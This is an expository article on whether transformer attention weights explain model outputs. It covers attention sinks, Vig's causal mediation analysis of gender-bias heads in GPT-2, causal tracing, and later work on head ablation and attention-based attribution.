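The thickest line in a BertViz picture of GPT-2 therefore often leads to a word that has little to do with the output. In the sentence about the doctor, a line to the first word, "The", mostly indicates that the head had no relevant word to attend to. The thin lines are harder to judge. If the first token's value vector is short, as BERT's vectors for [SEP] tend to be when [SEP] gets a large attention weight, the remaining 3% of the weight may supply much of what the head adds.

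Researchers now call such tokens attention sinks. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink in Transformers*, review more than 200 studies of them, the earliest from 2023. They stress that a sink must both receive a large share of attention and contribute little information. In LLaMA and other widely used language models, the first token often receives the largest weight in 98% of heads. Sinks also appear in image models, where they tend to be patches of plain background. The common explanation combines Vig's guess with the rule that a head's weights must sum to 1.

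Vig had suggested giving the model a dedicated null position to take up this attention. He was unsure whether this would improve performance, but thought it would make the model easier to interpret, because attention to the first word would then concern that word. Later researchers tried something similar, placing learned tokens before the text. Su and colleagues report that since 2025 much of the work has gone into removing sinks altogether. One approach is gated attention, which scales attention by a factor that depends on the input, so a head can reduce its contribution without putting weight on an irrelevant token. They report that gating also improves performance. Pictures of such models should be easier to read in this respect, though gating does not address the problem of mixed tokens.

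### When attention can be read directly

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe a case in which the simple reading of attention weights is correct. They analyzed small transformers made up only of attention layers and wrote the output as a sum of terms. For terms that involve a single head, the attention weights show which tokens the head takes information from, and the head's other matrices show how those tokens change the output. Other terms involve several heads, because a later head forms its queries, keys or values partly from an earlier head's output. A picture of one head cannot show this joint effect. The heads in GPT-2 small that detect a repeated name depend on earlier heads in this way. GPT-2 also has feed-forward networks, which add further steps between a head and the output.

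A survey by Bibal and colleagues, *Is Attention Explanation?* (2022), defends attention on different grounds. As Lopardo and colleagues summarize it, whether attention is explanation depends heavily on the task, and attention in BERT can provide reliable explanations for tasks that involve syntax. They mention Vig and Belinkov's work on GPT-2 as a similar result. But that work measured how well attention lines up with grammar, and the best-aligned head in the model attends to the previous token. This supports a claim about what the heads attend to, but explaining an output would also require showing that the output depends on those heads.

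Lopardo and colleagues worked out the relation between attention and saliency for a transformer small enough to treat exactly. It has one layer with $K$ heads and judges whether a text is positive. Its output is

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} \sum_t \alpha_t^{(i)} \, W^{(i)} v_t^{(i)}$$

where $v_t^{(i)}$ is the value vector of token $t$ in head $i$, and $W^{(i)}$ turns it into a score for or against a positive verdict. A token's contribution is its attention weight times this score. If the score is zero, the token adds nothing however much attention it receives. If the score is negative, attention makes the verdict less positive, which the weights cannot show because they are never below zero.

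In one example from Lopardo and colleagues, every method they tried marks "questionable" as important, but only two of the saliency methods show that it counts against a positive verdict. Attention ranks "popular" highest, whether they average the weights over the heads or take the largest, and no other method does. The researchers conclude that saliency methods give more useful explanations than attention weights alone. Their formulas also show why attention is often partly right. The attention weight is a factor in both the gradient and the scores from LIME, a method that removes words at random and records how the output changes. They caution that this may not hold in deeper models.

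Saliency methods have problems too, so Vig's advice to use them doesn't settle the question. Lopardo and colleagues cite studies in which different methods disagree, and say that none is entirely satisfactory. Hunklinger and Ferruz warn that common gradient methods often fail to capture how transformers work, and recommend comparing several methods. Even a perfect saliency score would show only how much "nurse" mattered to GPT-2's continuation. To learn whether the head he had found was responsible, Vig would have to change what that head does.

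## What did Vig's causal mediation analysis add, and where did causal methods go next?

Vig wanted BertViz users to be able to change a model as well as look at it, and his June 2019 paper listed modifying attention and editing individual neurons as future work. A year later, in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, he and his colleagues made such changes to GPT-2, though with code separate from BertViz.

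Vig and his coauthors wanted to close a gap between two kinds of research. Probing classifiers can show that a model's vectors contain certain information, but the model may not use it. Tests of behavior, such as sentences written to reveal a bias, show what the model does without linking it to anything inside the model. The paper doesn't mention Jain and Wallace or Wiegreffe and Pinter, so nothing in it suggests the dispute over attention prompted the work.

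Causal mediation analysis comes from the study of cause and effect in fields such as medicine. Suppose a drug gives patients headaches, the patients take aspirin, and the aspirin also affects their recovery. The analysis separates the part of the drug's effect that passes through the aspirin from the rest. In a language model, a change to the input takes the place of the drug, and an attention head or a neuron takes the place of the aspirin. Models are easier to study than patients in one respect, because a researcher can run the same model both with and without the change.

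### Total, direct and indirect effects

Take the prompt "The nurse said that". Vig and colleagues measure bias as the probability of "he" as the next word divided by the probability of "she". The model gives "he" 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of about 0.14. After "The man said that", the figures are 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of about 13.1. The total effect is the relative change in the ratio:

$$\frac{13.1}{0.14} - 1 \approx 92.6$$

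This number does not measure the amount of bias, because "man" should make "he" more likely. A model that gave "he" and "she" the same probability after "nurse" would still have a total effect of 12.1.

To find out how much of the effect passes through one component, Vig and colleagues mix the two runs. For the direct effect, they change "nurse" to "man" but hold the component at the value it had with "nurse". For the indirect effect, they leave "nurse" in place and give the component the value it would have had with "man":

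$$\text{indirect effect} = \frac{y(\text{nurse}, z_{\text{man}})}{y(\text{nurse})} - 1$$

Here $y$ is the ratio and $z_{\text{man}}$ is the component's value from the "man" run. The indirect effect is 0 if the swap leaves the ratio at 0.14, and 1 if it doubles the ratio to 0.28. Vig and colleagues average these effects over many sentences.

### Swapping the attention of "she" and "he"

To test attention heads, they used sentences from Winobias, a dataset for measuring gender bias in coreference resolution. One prompt is "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The continuation "was caring" implies that "she" is the nurse, and "was screaming" implies that she is the farmer. The measure is now the probability of "was screaming" divided by that of "was caring", and the change to the input is from "she" to "he". Testing a head takes three runs:

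1. Run the sentence with "she" and record the ratio.
2. Run it with "he" and record the head's attention weights.
3. Run it with "she" again, but with the weights from the "he" run in that head, and record the new ratio.

The relative change in the ratio between runs 1 and 3 is the head's indirect effect. GPT-2 reads from left to right, so changing the last word of the prompt cannot alter the attention from the words before it. The swap therefore replaces only the attention from the pronoun.

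In GPT-2 small, a few heads in the middle layers had much larger effects than the rest. Vig and colleagues then built up a group of heads, adding at each step the one that raised the joint effect most. Ten heads matched the effect of swapping all 144, partly because many of the others reduce the effect. The first six heads added came from layers 4 and 5. A GPT-2 with random weights showed no similar pattern, so the concentration comes from training.

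They also swapped all the heads at once. In every size of GPT-2 except the smallest, the swap had a larger effect than changing the pronoun while holding all attention weights fixed. Most of the pronoun's influence on the continuation therefore passes through attention weights. The remainder may come from the pronoun's own vector, since "he" could make "was caring" less likely regardless of whom it refers to.

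The main figures come from a selected set of sentences. Of the 160 Winobias examples, Vig and colleagues kept 87 for GPT-2 small, dropping those with a negative total effect and then the quarter of the remainder with the smallest effects. The average total effect was 0.249 in the selected sentences and 0.115 in all 160. Selecting sentences is reasonable when the aim is to locate an effect, and they report that the strongest heads overlap considerably across versions of the data. But 0.249 is too high as an estimate of how much the pronoun affects GPT-2 small in a typical sentence.

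### What the swap adds to the picture of head 5-10

A shorter version of the study, *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis* (2020), ranks the heads by their individual indirect effects. The top three are 5-8, 5-10 and 4-6. Vig had already picked out head 5-10 by eye in his visualization of the doctor and nurse example. It behaves the same way in the Winobias example, attending from "she" to "nurse" and from "he" to "farmer".

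Vig's guess about this head was therefore a good one. Across many sentences, its attention influences which continuation GPT-2 favors. The picture alone could not have established this, or shown how large the influence is and which other heads share it. Head 5-8 has a larger effect than 5-10, yet it attends to the words *after* the stereotypical candidate. Someone looking for coreference in BertViz could easily overlook a line from "she" to "examined". That line might still matter because the vector at "examined" can contain information about the nurse, though Vig and colleagues did not test this. Head 4-6 attends to the candidate that goes against the stereotype.

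The swap does not show that head 5-10 caused the continuations in Vig's 2019 example. To test that, someone would have to run the swap on the sentence about the doctor and the nurse and see whether GPT-2's continuations changed.

Vig and colleagues don't compare their method with Jain and Wallace's, but both methods replace attention weights while leaving the input unchanged. Wiegreffe and Pinter had objected that no trained model was known to produce Jain and Wallace's weights. The pronoun test answers part of this objection, because GPT-2 computes the new weights itself, for a sentence that differs by one word. The intervention is still artificial, because in ordinary use GPT-2 never applies the weights for "he" to the value vectors of a sentence with "she".

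### Other models and the reviewers' objections

Vig and colleagues found the same concentration in a few heads in Transformer-XL and XLNet, two other models that can score a continuation word by word. Results for BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa were mixed. These models learn to fill in masked words, so they have no single obvious way to score a continuation like "was caring", and Vig and colleagues tried six. For the larger BERT model, the total effect ranged from 0.303 to 0.950 depending on the method, and the effect was concentrated in a few heads under one method but not another. They suspect the scoring explains the disagreement. Until someone settles that, the finding applies to GPT-2 and similar models, and provides little evidence about BERT, which BertViz users also study.

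The reviews published by NeurIPS, which accepted the shorter version, raise a more basic objection. Mediation analysis normally assumes that no unmeasured factor affects both the mediator and the outcome. One reviewer said the paper left such assumptions unstated and warned that residual connections, which carry a token's vector past a layer, might violate them. In the longer version, Vig and colleagues respond that researchers need these assumptions mainly to infer effects from observed data, whereas with a trained model they can set the values and observe the result. This is a good answer when the goal is only to measure the effect of a swap. Another reviewer thought the experiments were too small and too narrow because they covered only gender and mostly professions, and that limit remains.

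Testing components one at a time can also miss what they do together. For attention heads in the GPT-2 models, the sum of the separate effects came within 11.3% of the joint effect, so ranking individual heads was reasonable. But for neurons in GPT-2 small, the separate effects on a set of sentences about professions added up to 4.0, while changing all the neurons at once had an effect of 112.3.

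### From attention heads to stored facts

Meng and colleagues applied a similar method, which they call causal tracing, to factual knowledge in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) describes causal tracing as essentially causal mediation analysis. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris". The researchers first run the prompt normally and record the probability of "Paris". They then add noise to the vectors for "Eiffel Tower", which makes "Paris" less likely. In a third run, they keep the noise but restore one internal value, at one token and one layer, to what it was in the normal run. If the probability of "Paris" recovers, that value carries information the model needs for the answer.

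Vig and colleagues put a changed value into a normal run. Meng and colleagues did the reverse, putting a normal value into a damaged run. Meng and colleagues' results pointed mainly to the feed-forward networks in the early and middle layers, especially at the last token of the subject. BertViz doesn't draw these networks. *Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (2023) describes a variant that separates the effects of attention and feed-forward networks by holding the feed-forward output at its damaged value, so that the restored value can't act through it.

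To check the result, Meng and colleagues edited the model's weights to change individual facts. Edits worked best at the last token of the subject and in the middle layers, which matches the tracing results. This supports their account but doesn't prove that the facts are stored there, because an edit could also override information from elsewhere in the model.

Attention heads matter more in other tasks, such as completing a sentence with the right name. *Interpretability in the Wild* replaced internal values in GPT-2 small to trace how the model does this.

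### Suppressing attention in reasoning models

Adding noise or removing a component can put a model into a state that never occurs in ordinary use. The output may then change because the state is strange, not because the component matters. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, faced this problem with a reasoning model, which writes out many steps before it answers. They wanted to know which sentences mattered in 20 solutions to math problems by a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The solutions averaged 144 sentences.

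They found "receiver heads" that focus on a few earlier sentences, often ones that state a plan or reconsider an earlier step. They point out that attention weights don't measure causality, so they also blocked all attention to one sentence at a time and measured how the model's predictions for later sentences changed. In one problem, the model first gives a number's length as 20 binary digits and later calculates 19. Blocking attention showed a strong link from the sentence that proposes rechecking the first answer to the one that states the conflict.

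Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that blocking attention puts the model in an unfamiliar state. As a check that doesn't alter the model's internal workings, they had the model rewrite its solution 100 times from a given sentence onward and compared what followed when that sentence was different. The two measures were positively correlated in 19 of the 20 solutions, but the average rank correlation was only 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. They consider this substantial, since the measures capture partly different things and rewriting is noisy. The correlation is still too low to trust either measure alone for a particular pair of sentences.

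They tested the receiver heads by removing them. With all 1,920 heads, the model solved 64.1% of a separate set of problems. Removing 128 heads made no significant difference, whichever heads they chose. Removing 512 receiver heads cut accuracy to 27.7%, compared with 37.3% after removing 512 other heads, nearly all chosen at random from the same layers. The heads that stand out by their attention patterns therefore matter more than the others, but the difference became clear only after the researchers removed over a quarter of the model's heads.

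### Why a head attends where it does

Removing a head can also understate its role if other heads take over its work. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, encountered this problem at Anthropic while studying Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave the model the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which it completes with "Sally". Their earlier method had shown that the model gets the name by attending to the first "Sally". They say this is not a useful explanation because it doesn't show why the model attends to that word and not to another.

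Their answer starts from the same calculation as Vig's neuron view. Instead of splitting it into vector entries, which have no obvious meaning, Kamath and colleagues split it into features, directions in the model's vectors that often correspond to a recognizable concept. A separate network learns these features from the model's internal values. Leaving out a bias and an error term, the score before softmax becomes

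$$\text{score} = \sum_{i,j} a_i b_j \, (u_i^\top W u_j)$$

where $a_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ at the attending token, $b_j$ is the strength of feature $j$ at the other token, $u_i$ and $u_j$ are the features' directions, and $W$ combines the head's query and key matrices. Each term is the contribution of one pair of features. For "Sally", large contributions came from features for names in general and from a feature for names of aunts and uncles.

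To test this, Kamath and colleagues removed the aunt-and-uncle feature at "Sally" from the attention calculation only, in 3% to 10% of the heads. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts. They think they had to change so many heads because later heads start attending to "Sally" when earlier ones stop. When they froze the attention of the other heads so that those couldn't compensate, changing fewer than half as many heads had the same effect. Such compensation was probably minor in Vig and colleagues' experiment on GPT-2, since the heads' separate effects added up to nearly their joint effect.

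In another test, the model had to say whether a banana is yellow. Some heads attend from the color to "banana" when the two match, and others when they don't. Replacing the "yellow" feature with "red" in the queries shifted attention from the first group to the second and changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". This is much stronger evidence than a picture of the same heads, because the researchers predicted both changes.

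The method explains an attention score, but the attention weight also depends on the scores of all the other tokens. A head may attend to "Sally" partly because something lowers other tokens' scores, and so far Kamath and colleagues can find such cases only by hand.

### Learning which heads to trust

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, take up the 2019 dispute directly. They cite both sides and ask whether attention weights can predict what happens when part of the input is removed. Averaging the weights over all heads, a common shortcut, works for some models and fails badly for others. Their method, AT2, gives each head its own coefficient:

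$$\text{influence of } s = \sum_{l,h} \theta_{lh} \, A_{lh}(s)$$

Here $A_{lh}(s)$ is the attention that head $h$ in layer $l$ gives to a passage $s$ while the model writes its answer, and $\theta_{lh}$ is the coefficient that sets how much to rely on that head. To learn the coefficients, the researchers take 2,000 examples, hide random parts of each input 32 times, and record how the probability of the model's answer changes, which takes about 64,000 runs. AT2 can then score a new text from its attention weights without hiding anything.

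In one example, Phi-3.5-mini answers a question about the shortest field goal in a football game. One head attends to the distances of the three field goals, while two others attend to seemingly unrelated parts of the report. Averaging all the heads gives the highest score to an apparently arbitrary token. AT2 gives high scores to the relevant tokens, and its results are similar to those from hiding parts of the report 256 times. Across several datasets and three models, AT2 beat both averaged attention and a gradient method, and did about as well as repeatedly hiding parts of each new text. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies the same idea to models that reason about images, using every head's attention to predict the effect of blocking a region of the picture.

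These results suggest that Jain and Wallace were right to distrust raw attention weights, but that the weights contain usable information about what influenced an output. Researchers need interventions to find out which heads provide this information. Even then, a large coefficient shows only that a head's attention helps predict which passages matter. The head may have little effect on the answer, and checking this would require a test like the one Vig and colleagues ran on head 5-10.
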